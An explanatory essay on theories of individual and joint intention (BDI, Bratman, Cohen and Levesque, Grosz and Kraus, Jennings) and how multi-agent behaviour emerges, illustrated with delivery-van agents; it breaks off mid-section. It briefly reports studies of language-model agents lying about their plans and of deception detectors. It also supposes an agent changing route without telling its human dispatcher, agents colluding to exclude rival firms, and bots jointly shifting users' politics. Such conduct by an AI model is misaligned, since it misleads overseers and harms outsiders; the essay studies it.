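# From individual and joint intentions to global behaviour in multi-agent systems: predictability, security and consistency

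## Intentions, joint intentions and global behaviour: the basic ideas

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. An agent is a person or program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. Examples include drivers in a city, traders on an exchange and, increasingly, programs built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note that groups of AI agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to military commanders. They reserve "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed programs, but acknowledge that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear.

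Global behaviour is what the system does as a whole, such as settling on a convention, crashing a market or putting up a building. The members may have planned it together, or each may have planned only a small piece of it. Sometimes it suits none of them.

Suppose three courier firms share a depot and run twenty vans between them. Each van has its own agent, a program that picks the route and the order of deliveries. The agents share the roads and a single loading bay, and they can send messages to one another.

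### Intention, desire and prediction

A delivery agent can want to finish early, save fuel and please a customer on Mill Street all at once, and it does no harm if some of these desires conflict. An intention is a goal or plan the agent has committed to, which persists until there is reason to drop it. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, the most influential one, intentions control conduct, resist reconsideration and prompt further reasoning about means (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intention*, 2009). An agent that intends to reach Mill Street by ten has to find a route there, and it should not also intend to be across town at ten. Even the strongest desire carries no such requirements. Bratman argues that intentions are useful because they let an agent decide in advance, carry out long projects and coordinate with others, who can plan around its decisions. Some philosophers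 reply that there is no separate duty to keep one's intentions consistent, only the ordinary reasons for doing one thing or another. The dispute matters less for software, since a designer can build the requirement in.

Intentions also differ from predictions, although the same words can express either. "I am going to fail this exam", an example in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, could be a prediction or a plan. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, distinguished the two by how a speaker would justify them. A speaker supports a prediction with evidence that something will happen, and an intention with reasons for doing it. Her best-known illustration is a man with a shopping list and a detective who follows him, writing down what he buys. If either list doesn't match the basket, as Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, the shopper changes the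 basket, while the detective changes his list. Similarly, if an agent at the depot plans six drops and its van has made only five, the agent should send the van to the sixth, while a traffic monitor that logged six should correct its log.

Many philosophers hold that anyone who intends to do something also believes they will do it. If so, an agent that announces an intention gives its listeners some evidence about what it will do, and much of a group's coordination depends on how reliable that evidence is.

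Computer scientists turned this philosophy into a design for software, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. In Rao and Georgeff's version (*BDI Agents*, 1995), beliefs hold the program's information about its surroundings, desires hold its objectives (which may be incompatible), and intentions hold its currently chosen course of action. They use air-traffic management to show why a program should store its intention. The wind can shift while the program is still working out a landing sequence. A program that followed decision theory would choose again after every change, which takes time and risks producing an answer that is already out of date. A conventional program would run its plan to the end regardless. A program that stores its intention can keep to its course and reconsider only when something significant changes. This works only if the program can detect significant changes immediately,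 which Rao and Georgeff explicitly assume.

Rao and Georgeff describe several policies for how firmly an agent should hold to its intentions. Suppose an agent from the depot is on its way to Mill Street when news arrives that the bridge has closed. A blindly committed agent refuses any belief that conflicts with its plan, so it drives to the bridge. A single-minded agent accepts the news and drops the plan. An open-minded agent would also drop it if its desires changed, for example if saving fuel came to matter more than that delivery. Rao and Georgeff decline to name one commitment strategy as right for all agents. In a group, an agent that reconsiders less often is easier for others to plan around but copes worse with surprises.

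### Intentions in agents built on language models

An engineer can read a BDI program's intentions directly from its intention store. An agent built on a language model usually has no such store, so observers have to infer its intentions from the plan it writes before acting, the messages it sends and the actions it takes. Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) have experimented with combining BDI and language models in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*.

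An agent's private plan, public announcement and action can differ. An agent might write in its private notes that it will take the ring road, tell the others that it will take the back streets, and then take the ring road. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, studied this possibility by having agents state a private plan, then make a public announcement, then act. With all three on record, an experimenter can check whether an agent that broke its announcement had already planned to do so or changed course later.

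Whether a language model has intentions in any deeper sense is disputed. Interpretationism, one philosophical view, holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it has them, and acts rationally on them, predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the belief half of this view. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, some of them probability estimates and others decisions or bets. They then inferred a single number per case, the model's supposed degree of belief, from one kind of answer and used it to predict the other kind. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked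 the real answers well, scoring between 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predictions were much worse for weaker models.

That is decent evidence that "belief" is a useful word for strong models, at least in yes-or-no problems of this kind. It does not automatically extend to intentions, because a test of intention would have to check whether a model keeps to a plan over time and gives it up for good reasons. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs shift as it reasons, so it can make sense to attribute beliefs to a single running copy rather than to the underlying model. This matters at the depot, where twenty agents may all run on one model and still be separate agents, with different information and plans.

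There are also serious doubts about attributing intentions to language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts them with animals. An observer who knows that a dog wants food can infer from its movements where it believes the food is. With a language model, both the goal and the belief are uncertain, and many combinations fit the same behaviour. In pure conversation, the model only talks, so an observer has no other actions to compare with its words. Delivery agents are an easier case because an observer can also see where the van goes. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats models' reports about themselves as weak evidence, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems genuinely have the intentionality people attribute to them.

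The predictive sense of intention is probably enough for forecasting what a group will do. In this sense, an agent intends to take the ring road if it will keep heading there despite minor disturbances, look for ways to get there, and stop when the reason for going disappears. If it does none of this, it did not intend to take the ring road, whatever it wrote in its plan.

### A round, a rescue and a jam

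Each agent at the depot normally intends to complete its own round. These are parallel individual intentions. They may look alike, and the agents may know about one another's, but each agent would keep its own intention even if the other vans stayed parked.

Suppose a delivery van breaks down with forty parcels on board, and five agents, each with a van, undertake to deliver them together, each taking a share and relying on the others for the rest. They have a joint intention, a shared commitment to do something as a group, though theories differ on what a joint intention consists of. An observer might not be able to distinguish these five vans from five that happen to have business in the same street until one gets stuck. Agents with a joint intention would then divide its parcels among the remaining vans, while agents on separate rounds would drive on.

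The jam forms even though every agent has a sensible intention and carries it out. Suppose the ring road takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every van on it, and the back streets always take 25. At eight o'clock all twenty agents look at the same map, see an empty ring road and choose it, so each trip takes 30 minutes. If five of the vans had taken the back streets, all twenty would have arrived in 25.

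Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, define intention by the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. Their definition lets an agent foresee a side effect, such as a traffic jam, without intending it. The jam is unintended in this sense because an agent that finds the ring road clear does not then seek out a jam. But an agent may still be responsible for what it does not intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a man paid to pump water into a house who continues after learning that the water is poisoned. He does not intend to harm the people inside, yet he poisons them intentionally. Similarly, the fact that nobody intended a jam can be a poor excuse if the agents or their owners knew it would happen.

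### Emergence

The jam is a case of emergence, in which global behaviour arises from interaction without being specified in any single agent. Hammond and colleagues define emergent behaviours as those that a complex entity exhibits but none of its parts exhibits when viewed individually. They exclude mere accumulation, which is all that happens when twenty vans carry twenty times the load of one. The jam fits their definition because no van can produce one alone.

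They then distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent goals. An emergent capability is something a group can do but none of its members can do alone. For example, a termite colony builds mounds proficiently, even though a single termite may be unable to build one. For AI, they imagine narrow tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals that together could design dangerous compounds none of them could design alone. In the courier example, vans with short-range batteries could relay parcels to a village beyond the range of any one van.

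A group's emergent goals are what it tends to pursue, however well or badly it achieves them. Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing a goal only when doing so helps to predict behaviour. The goal of building a mound predicts a termite colony's behaviour very well, though it may be unreasonable to ascribe that goal to a single termite. They also imagine moderation bots on a social network that together push users' politics in one direction, although each bot only raises engagement or filters out unwanted content.

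By this standard the jam is emergent but is not a goal of any agent or of the fleet. If the ring road is widened, the jam goes away, and nothing in the fleet's behaviour works to bring it back. In a different pattern, each agent of the largest firm follows a harmless-looking rule, to wait near the loading bay whenever one of the firm's vans is inside, and the firm's vans end up occupying the bay all morning. If the depot opens a second bay and they soon fill that one too, an observer will predict the queue better by treating them as a group that tries to keep its rivals out, although no agent has such a plan.

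It is hard to say how often this happens among advanced AI agents. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues called the subject speculative and knew of no example of collective agency among agents built on language models, although simple termite-inspired robots had already built large structures without central control. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) used two scenarios, one about a smart electricity grid and one about social welfare, to identify which types of emergent behaviour produce risks for a whole system. Such scenarios are useful for finding possibilities but provide little evidence of how likely they are.

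### What people ask of global behaviour

People who depend on a multi-agent system want to know in advance what it will do (predictability). They want it to keep its required properties when some agents or messages are faulty or hostile (security). They also want its behaviour to stay consistent with the group's strategy, balance of power and culture, meaning its conventions, norms and shared values (consistency). A system can meet any two of these demands and fail the third.

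Predictability can fail without security or consistency failing. Suppose the agents are so sensitive to the morning's traffic that one van leaving ten seconds late can shift the whole fleet from the ring road to the back streets. All the parcels still arrive by evening, even when a van breaks down or a false message circulates, and the firms' agreements hold. But nobody can tell the residents at dawn which streets will be full of vans.

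A calmer fleet can be predictable and still insecure. Suppose its agents believe every road-closure notice that any of them posts, and the dispatcher can forecast their movements to the minute. Trusting one another's notices is part of the fleet's culture, and every agent has the same power to post them, as the firms intended. Then a sensor on one van sticks and reports that the ring road is closed. All twenty vans divert, and half the day's parcels arrive late. The dispatcher could have forecast that too, given the fault. Each agent handled the notice as it should have, and the weakness lay in the connections between them. Hammond and colleagues reserve the term "multi-agent security" for vulnerabilities like this, which appear specifically when many agents interact.

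Consistency is the easiest requirement to overlook, because a system can appear to run smoothly without it. A fleet of vans can be predictable and robust against faults and false messages, yet still upset the balance of power among the firms, change their culture or depart from their strategy. The balance of power shifts if the firms agreed on equal turns at the loading bay, but the largest firm's vans always get there first and the two small firms always load last. The culture changes if the custom of letting chilled goods through first dies out. The fleet departs from the firms' strategy if they planned to serve the outlying villages daily, but the agents count completed drops and leave the villages until Friday.

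Agents can also clash when each is consistent with a different culture. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, which have them pull over to the left. When the two had to clear a path together, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations because each followed its own convention. Untrained copies failed in 2 of 40. The models are old and the simulation is small. Hammond and colleagues expect such clashes to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, except where there is no time to talk, and an approaching ambulance is a fair example.

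### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish what must happen if certain assumptions hold. Given the travel times above, no agent can save time by switching when fifteen vans take the ring road and five take the back streets, and this is true of any fleet with those travel times. Experiments are a better way to find out whether real agents would ever arrive at that split. A researcher can put actual agents in a simulated town, change one thing, such as whether they see one another's plans, and measure the difference. The simulated town is the weak point, because it is hard to build a test environment close enough to the real world for the results to transfer. Hammond and colleagues note this difficulty, and also that experiments with many copies of a model are very expensive.

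Observing deployed agents avoids that problem because the roads and customers are real. But each day happens only once, with no second fleet for comparison, and the investigator has only the logs that somebody chose to keep. One documented jam proves that jams can happen, but it cannot show how common they are or whether a different rule at the depot would have prevented this one.

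## Theories of how individual intentions become a joint intention

Five agents who share out a stranded van's parcels may drive exactly as they would on five separate rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a similar, well-known case from the philosopher John Searle. When rain starts to fall on a park, everyone there runs to a shelter in the middle. On another occasion, a dance troupe makes the same movements there as part of a performance. Only the dancers are acting together, so joint action must involve more than the movements.

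A joint intention also requires more than awareness of one another. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, imagines two friends walking down Fifth Avenue with a stranger alongside. All three keep pace without colliding, each does what suits him best given what the others are doing, and all of them can see this. A game theorist would call this an equilibrium under common knowledge, but the description fits the stranger as well as the friends. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, draw a similar contrast between ordinary traffic, which signs and rules coordinate without any teamwork, and drivers who decide to travel as a convoy, who seem to act more like a single agent.

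The philosophers Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed that members of a group have a joint intention when each intends to do their own part, believes the conditions for success hold, and believes that the members mutually believe this. (Agents mutually believe something when each believes it, each believes that the others believe it, and so on without end.) Searle replied with the example of a class of business graduates who have all read Adam Smith. Each intends to pursue selfish interests and, trusting the invisible hand, sees this as their part in helping humanity. The graduates seem to meet Tuomela and Miller's conditions, yet they do not act together.

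### We-intentions, meshing plans and obligations

Searle concluded that no combination of ordinary intentions amounts to a joint one. In his view, each participant has a "we-intention", a basic kind of intention that they might express as "we are running to the shelter". It exists in individual heads, because Searle did not want to posit a group mind. A passer-by who starts pushing a stalled car can therefore have the we-intention "we are pushing the car" even if the person next to them is only stretching before a run, or if the passer-by is hallucinating and nobody else is there.

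Searle does not explain how the participants' intentions have to fit together, which is the bigger gap in his account when predicting what a group will do. For example, two friends can each have a we-intention for this afternoon, one that they go to the beach and the other that they go to the library.

Bratman tries to explain how individual intentions fit together into a shared intention, using only people's ordinary intentions. He starts from the purposes of shared intentions, which are mainly to coordinate people's actions and plans and to give them a framework for bargaining about how to proceed. He then looks for a set of individual intentions that would serve these purposes. When two people share an intention to paint a house, each intends that they paint it, that their detailed plans mesh so that both plans can succeed together, and to act partly because of the other's intentions.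 All of this is common knowledge between them. If one plans to paint the whole house green and the other plans to paint it purple, they do not yet share the intention. People can share an intention for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of legislators from rival parties who pass a law together, each for reasons the other finds unacceptable.

This account could be circular, because "we paint the house together" already seems to mean joint action. Bratman answers that he needs only a weak sense of "together", in which the stranger on Fifth Avenue is also walking together with the two friends, and that his other conditions add what makes the action joint.

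David Velleman argued that people can intend only what they take to be up to them, so if two friends each have a say in whether they dine together, neither alone can intend that they do. His solution makes each intention conditional on the other. But if each of two delivery vans will set off only if the other does, both can reasonably stay parked. Bratman suggests that an agent can intend a joint result if it can reasonably predict that its partners will do their part, much as someone can intend to sunbathe this afternoon given a good forecast. If he is right, joint intention requires some predictability beforehand. For example, one of five vans can intend that they deliver forty parcels between them only if it has some idea of what the other four will do.

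Margaret Gilbert thinks these theories leave out what the participants owe one another. In her best-known example, Jack and Sue are walking together when Jack strides ahead too fast for Sue to keep up. Sue, unlike a bystander, is entitled to rebuke him. Gilbert explains this entitlement by a joint commitment, which she treats as basic, as Searle treats the we-intention. The commitment takes effect once everyone has openly expressed readiness to enter it, and nobody can cancel it without the others' agreement.

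Bratman agrees that participants in joint action often have obligations to one another, but he thinks these are ordinary moral obligations arising from promises and reliance, and that joint action can exist without them. He imagines two fans of Ayn Rand who sing a duet after each has announced that there are no obligations. If one stops halfway, the other may be surprised but has no grounds for complaint. He also considers people who carry out ethnic cleansing together. They are acting jointly, but it is hard to believe that any of them owes it to the others to continue. Gilbert replies that participants have a special, non-moral obligation that exists even when one partner has coerced the other.

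The duet is a strong counterexample to her view, and her reply risks making the obligation little more than another name for taking part. Critics also point out that openly expressing readiness to one another itself looks like a joint activity, which would make her account circular. Still, a weaker version of her view, in which participants owe each other something but can withdraw unilaterally, avoids the first objection.

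A programmer has to choose a rule for when one of the five rescue vans may leave the group. Gilbert's account requires the others' consent, while Bratman's lets the van leave without it, although the van may be breaking a promise. The programmer could also find a different rule.

### SharedPlans

Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, turned a view close to Bratman's into a specification for software. Their main example is a dinner for which Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together.

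Grosz and Kraus distinguish intending to do something from intending that something be the case. In their example, Kate intends to make the appetizer, so she has to work out how. She also intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna. She does not have to work out how to make lasagna, but this second intention stops her from planning to use the only lasagna pan and leads her to consider helping Dan if he runs into trouble. Grosz and Kraus use intentions that something be the case to explain both helpfulness and the meshing of plans, so they do not need a separate attitude of joint intention.

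A group has a SharedPlan when its members mutually believe in a recipe (a set of smaller actions that would together accomplish the task), intend that the group carry it out, intend that their partners succeed, and have individual or shared plans for those actions. Much of this can be incomplete at the start. The group may know only how it will find a recipe, provided that it has a complete plan for filling in the gaps. Even when the plan is finished, there may be no member who knows all of it. For example, Kate and Dan both have to believe that Dan has a workable lasagna recipe, but only Dan has to know it.

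This division of knowledge makes planning manageable, but it lets some conflicts through. If Kate doesn't know that Dan's lasagna needs mushrooms, she might plan to use them all in mushroom puffs. Grosz and Kraus forbid an agent to hold intentions that it believes conflict, but Kate doesn't know about this conflict. To catch every conflict, the agents would have to work out everything their partners might do or continuously report their full plans, and Grosz and Kraus consider neither practical. Similarly, two of the rescue vans could have a genuine joint intention but both count on the last free charging point, so that one of them runs out of power.

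### Persistent goals and joint persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque's theory is stricter about leaving. They developed the joint version with José Nunes in *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990), which builds it from a definition of individual commitment. Kumar (2006) later stated the definitions slightly more fully in *A Formal Semantics of Teamwork and Multi-agent Conversations*. In the formulas, *x* and *y* are agents, *p* is the goal, such as "both vans have reached the hill village today", and *q* is a background reason for having the goal, such as "the village shop still wants its order".

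Agent *x* has a persistent goal *p*, relative to *q*, when all three of these clauses hold:

- *x* believes that *p* is not yet true.
- *x* has the goal that *p* become true at some point.
- *x* keeps that goal at least until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* can never be true, or that *q* is false.

In symbols, let B mean "*x* believes that", G "*x* has the goal that", ◇ "at some point from now on", □ "always from now on" and ¬ "not", with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or". If R stands for the beliefs that release *x* from the goal, then:

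R = B(*p*) ∨ B(□¬*p*) ∨ B(¬*q*)

Persistent goal = B(¬*p*) ∧ G(◇*p*) ∧ [G(◇*p*) at least until R]

An intention is then a persistent goal to have done an action while believing throughout that one was doing it. The belief condition rules out succeeding by accident.

Levesque and colleagues show that this cannot be extended to a pair simply by treating them as one agent and replacing "believes" with "mutually believe". Suppose *x* learns privately that *p* is impossible. An agent's goals have to be consistent with its beliefs, so *x* must drop *p* at once. But the pair's goal was supposed to last until they mutually believed that it was impossible, and *y* knows nothing yet. Releasing both agents as soon as mutual belief in the goal lapses would not help, because any doubt about a partner would then end the agreement.

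Their solution is to ask for something weaker than a goal. In Kumar's version, *x* has a weak achievement goal towards *y* when one of these is true:

- *x* does not believe that *p* is true, and has the goal that it become true.
- *x* believes that *p* is true, and has the goal that *x* and *y* mutually believe this.
- *x* believes that *p* can never be true, and has the goal that they mutually believe this.
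- *x* believes that *q* is false, and has the goal that they mutually believe this.

So an agent with a weak achievement goal is either working on the job or trying to tell its partner why it has stopped. When both agents mutually believe that each has such a goal towards the other, they have a weak mutual goal. They have an ordinary mutual goal when they mutually believe that both want *p* to come true. With M for "*x* and *y* mutually believe that", and S for the mutual beliefs that release the pair, the joint definition is:

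S = M(*p*) ∨ M(□¬*p*) ∨ M(¬*q*)

Joint persistent goal = M(¬*p*) ∧ mutual goal ∧ [weak mutual goal at least until S]

Two agents have a joint persistent goal when three conditions hold. They mutually believe that the job is not yet done, and they mutually believe that they both want it done. They also keep their weak mutual goal at least until they mutually believe that the job is done, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it has gone.

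A joint persistent goal implies that each agent is individually committed to *p*, leaving *q* aside. Levesque and colleagues prove this by considering any later moment at which an agent *x* believes neither that *p* is true nor that it is impossible. The agents cannot then mutually believe either of these things, because mutual belief includes the belief of each agent. The weak mutual goal is therefore still in force, and *x* still has a weak achievement goal. An agent can have such a goal without wanting *p* only if it believes that *p* is true or impossible, so *x* must want *p*. This answers Searle's puzzle about where the individual intentions come from if a joint intention is more than their sum.

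### The convoy

Levesque and colleagues argue that individual intentions are not enough to make a convoy. Suppose two vans are driving to a hill village, and only the lead agent knows the way. Each agent intends only to do its part for as long as the other does, and they mutually believe this. If the lead turns off the main road, the follower could conclude that the lead is lost and make other plans. If the follower stops with engine trouble, the lead could assume that the follower now knows the way and drive on. Even if neither agent would make these mistakes, the follower might not stop for fear that the lead would misread it.

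Now suppose the two agents have a joint persistent goal. Halfway there, the lead receives a notice that a landslide has closed the only road for the day, but the follower has not received it.

| Stage | Lead agent's goal | Following agent's goal | Joint persistent goal | Weak mutual goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vans set off | Both vans reach the village | Both vans reach the village | In force | In force |
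| The lead privately learns of the landslide | Both agents mutually believe the trip is impossible | Both vans reach the village | Ended | In force |
| Both mutually believe the trip is impossible | None from this agreement | None from this agreement | Ended | Ended |

At the second stage the lead can no longer aim for the village, so the joint persistent goal ends. The weak mutual goal survives because the agents do not yet mutually believe that the trip is impossible. The lead now falls under the third of the four cases in the definition of a weak achievement goal, so it must try to make the impossibility mutually believed. Levesque and colleagues prove that this new goal is itself persistent, provided the lead does not change its mind about the landslide. The lead therefore cannot turn round and drive home until it has got the message through to the follower, by radio or by flashing its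 lights and pulling over.

The follower is bound too, so it cannot drop the goal merely because it sees the lead slow down and suspects that something is wrong. It can do so only when it believes that the vans have arrived, that they never will, or that the shop has cancelled. It may therefore drive a few miles for nothing. Levesque and colleagues argue that the policy is still rational, because a partner who knows better has committed itself to saying so, whereas a convoy whose members quit at the first doubt would soon break up. They compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's safest choice leaves both worse off.

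The duty to inform makes each van easier to predict. A turn off the main road could mean a short cut, a breakdown or a change of mind, but the duty lets the follower usually ignore the last possibility. The follower can also treat silence as evidence that the lead still thinks the trip is possible. But silence is informative only if partners report quickly, and the definition requires only that the agents reach mutual belief eventually, so a designer who wants a predictable convoy should add a time limit.

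The theory gives no way to tell which agents are sincere. If the follower distrusts the lead's motives, or believes that the lead distrusts the follower's, the two have no mutual belief and no joint commitment, even if one of them thinks they do. Levesque and colleagues expect treaties between suspicious states to be fragile for the same reason.

A joint intention adds shared awareness to a joint persistent goal. The agents commit to having done an action together while mutually believing throughout that they are doing it. Levesque and colleagues expect this to produce the small signals common in cooperative work, such as "ready" at the start and "uh-huh" along the way. They also point out that a joint intention does not commit a member to doing its own part no matter what happens. For example, someone who has agreed to help carry a piano has no reason to lift one end alone. The partners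 also do not have to check in after every step, though Kumar describes a stricter "lockstep" mode in which they do.

Grosz and Kraus find the duty to inform too rigid. In their model, an agent can drop an intention because, for example, it is short of resources. If it leaves the group altogether, whether it tells its partners depends on its other intentions, such as a wish to work with them again. They observe that some people explain themselves when they leave and others do not, and that designers can build either kind of agent. This is a fair description of people, but Cohen and Levesque's rule is more useful for a convoy in fog, because the follower may have no other way of finding out.

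### From definitions to working systems

Nicholas Jennings turned to joint intentions because his software kept failing without them. *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments* (Jennings, 1992) describes GRATE, a framework he applied to managing an electricity network in northern Spain. Several programs worked together to detect and diagnose faults, and they cooperated well until something unexpected happened. Then they failed in the same ways as the convoy. Some carried on with a goal that another program had already identified as obsolete. Others dropped a request when something more important came up, without telling the program that had made it, and others waited for the results of tasks that no program was doing any more.

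Jennings responded with a model he called joint responsibility, which kept the joint persistent goal and added a commitment to the plan for reaching it. Separating the two commitments is useful because a plan can fail while its goal is still worth pursuing, in which case the team should look for another plan before it disbands. The model also sets conditions that a team must meet before it starts. In the new system, GRATE*, an organising agent proposes the joint action to possible members, and they reply. It then proposes a contribution for each member, which the member can accept or modify to fit its existing intentions. Finally, the organising agent announces the start.

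Once work is under way, each agent monitors it for specific kinds of trouble: the reason for the goal no longer holds, the goal has become unattainable, the plan no longer leads to the goal, the plan cannot be carried out, or an agent has departed from it. Jennings expressed the model as production rules, which pair a condition with a response. For instance, if new measurements show that there is no fault, an agent should stop its diagnosis and tell the others so that they can stop too. The agent only has to recognise which kind of trouble has occurred, and the general rule determines whom to tell, so the designer does not have to foresee every way in which a diagnosis can go wrong.

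Jennings compared teams that used these rules with teams that had no explicit model of joint action and with selfish problem solvers. He varied the chance of error, the delay in communication and the processing power available for coordination. Grosz and Kraus summarise the results as showing that telling the group about failed commitments reduced wasted work. Jennings reports that the teams using the rules stayed highly coherent even in the most unpredictable conditions. This is good evidence that the duty to inform is worth the extra messages it requires, at least for a few programs whose single designer built in the rules. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents built on language models would honour such commitments.

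Teams that mix people and programs need a broader agreement, which researchers on human teamwork call the basic compact. It is a commitment, usually tacit, to take part in the joint activity and do the coordinating work it requires. Each party is willing to give up some of its short-term goals for the shared one, helps to repair misunderstandings, and signals if it becomes unable or unwilling to continue. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* criticises one definition of coordination, as simply managing the dependencies between activities, for leaving out how people resolve conflicting goals.

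The compact resembles Cohen and Levesque's duty to inform but covers more cases. Suppose a van's agent finds a better route and takes it without telling the human dispatcher, who has just sent a mechanic to meet the van on the old one. The delivery is still possible, so a joint persistent goal to deliver the parcels does not require a message. But the agent has broken the compact, because it left the dispatcher with a false belief about the route that mattered to the work.

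### When messages can go missing

Levesque and colleagues assume that agents can always reach the mutual belief they need. The coordinated attack problem shows that this is a large assumption. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone, and they can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. One general sends the message "attack at dawn". She will not attack unless she knows that it arrived, so the other sends a confirmation. He does not know whether his confirmation arrived, so he needs one in return, and the need for further confirmations never ends.

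A cleverer exchange of messages does not help. Suppose a procedure guaranteed that the generals either both attack or both stay put. Among all the cases in which they both attack, consider one with the fewest delivered messages, and suppose that number is above zero. If the enemy instead captures the last of those messengers, and any sent afterwards, the sender of that last message notices no difference and still attacks. The procedure guarantees coordination, so the other general must attack too. Both then attack with one fewer message delivered, which contradicts the assumption that the original case had the fewest. The number must therefore be zero, which means that the generals would attack even if no message arrived, and so a guaranteed procedure cannot make the attack depend on the messages.

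When the lead van radios news of the landslide, it faces the two generals' problem. Each confirmation adds one more layer of "she believes that he believes", but mutual belief has infinitely many layers. On a strict reading, the lead van could exchange acknowledgements forever without reaching mutual belief.

Levesque and colleagues themselves offer one way to avoid messages, through the background reason *q*. For example, the agents can agree in advance that their commitment expires at noon. If their clocks are synchronized, both will know when it has lapsed without exchanging messages. Agents can also avoid messages by observing the same facts, as when two agents are parked in front of the same landslide and can see each other.

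Kumar's solution is to let agents assume mutual belief by default after a single message, without confirmation. They can do this because beliefs can be false. An assumption that is nearly always right is enough for the vans, which don't need the guarantee that the generals want. If the radio loses one message in ten, independently each time, sending the news three times leaves a one in a thousand chance that the follower hears nothing.

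I think the coordinated attack problem therefore rules out the guarantee but leaves most of the theory's practical value intact. Some risk remains, but a designer can choose what happens when a message is lost. If the lead stays at the last junction until it hears from the follower or sees it arrive, a lost message causes an hour's delay, whereas if it drives home after its third message, a lost message can leave the follower alone on a mountain road.

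### Singh's objection

The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that these theories reduce social relations to the mental states of individuals. He treated a social commitment as a relation in which a debtor owes a creditor some action or result. The relation belongs to a social setting with rules about who can create, transfer or cancel it, and it does not depend on what either party believes. Suppose one courier firm has agreed to carry another's chilled goods on Fridays, and on Thursday night it replaces all its agents' software. The new agents may have no beliefs or goals about chilled goods, but the firm still owes the delivery.

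He also argued on practical grounds that when several companies' programs deal with one another, none of them can inspect the others' internal workings. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether an agent follows a rule that it must have certain beliefs and goals, but they can check a rule about what it owes against what it does.

Kumar agrees that a joint persistent goal is not a social commitment in Singh's sense, because a debtor can owe something to a creditor who has no matching commitment. But he argues that a persistent version of the weak achievement goal, which he uses for the one-way case, amounts to a social commitment once the agent has made it public. He also proves that two such goals, one dependent on the other, together form a joint persistent goal if the agents mutually believe that they have them and that the job is not yet done. Observers can infer an agent's commitment from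 what it openly communicates. They can also test for it, for example by letting an agent discover that its task is impossible and seeing whether it tells its partner.

These replies answer the practical point better than the deeper one. Tests can show that an agent usually behaves as if it had the right goals, which may be all that its partners need, but they do not explain why the courier firm still owes Friday's delivery after its agents have forgotten about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related argument by Brian Epstein that some group actions depend on conditions outside the members' relations to one another. For instance, certain bodies can act only after an official has convened a meeting, whatever their members intend.

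The two approaches can be used together. A designer who controls all the agents in a team can give them joint persistent goals, as Jennings did. Firms that do not trust one another's software would do better to record who owes what to whom. Singh's objection applies even more strongly to agents built on language models, which usually have no intention store that even their designers could read.

### Outsiders and side effects

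In all these theories the shared goal can be almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses Bratman's case of a pillager and a lazy plunderer who raid a village together. Philosophers disagree about whether the plunderer owes his partner more effort, but the villagers have grounds for complaint either way. At the depot, the agents of the largest firm could form an exemplary joint intention to keep the small firms' vans out of the loading bay. They would mesh their plans, cover for one another and report promptly when a van failed to block the entrance. The small firms would be better off if these agents cooperated less well.

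Side effects are easier to miss. Suppose the convoy is holding up an ambulance that only the follower can see. Under the joint persistent goal, the follower has no duty to tell the lead, because the ambulance doesn't affect whether the vans can reach the village or whether the shop still wants its order. Under a SharedPlan, the follower would mention the ambulance only if it affected an intention the follower already had. The harm can also be greater than any member could cause alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses polluters who each pursue their own projects and together cause severe environmental damage that none of them intends. Philosophers disagree about whether the polluters do this jointly. Even a group that deliberates carefully can reach a verdict that none of its members holds.

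A designer could write protection for outsiders into the background reason *q*, for example by making the convoy's commitment depend on the road staying clear for emergency vehicles. The follower would then have to tell the lead about the ambulance. But this works only for harms someone anticipated. Even then, if *q* turns out to be false, the agents are free to abandon the trip once both know it, but the definition doesn't require them to pull over. That requirement has to come from a norm or law that binds the drivers regardless of what they have agreed.

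## Why a group's behaviour can depart from what its members intend

The convoy that holds up an ambulance harms someone outside the group, but groups also do things that their own members don't want, even when every member is sensible and honest. This can happen when members vote to combine their judgments, when each waits to see what the others do, when their goals conflict, or when they keep adjusting to one another.

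### Combining judgments

Suppose the three courier firms share a heavy van, and one agent from each firm votes on whether to send it over the old bridge. They have agreed to send it if and only if the bridge is open and the van is under the weight limit.

| | Is the bridge open? | Is the van under the limit? | Send the van? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
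| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

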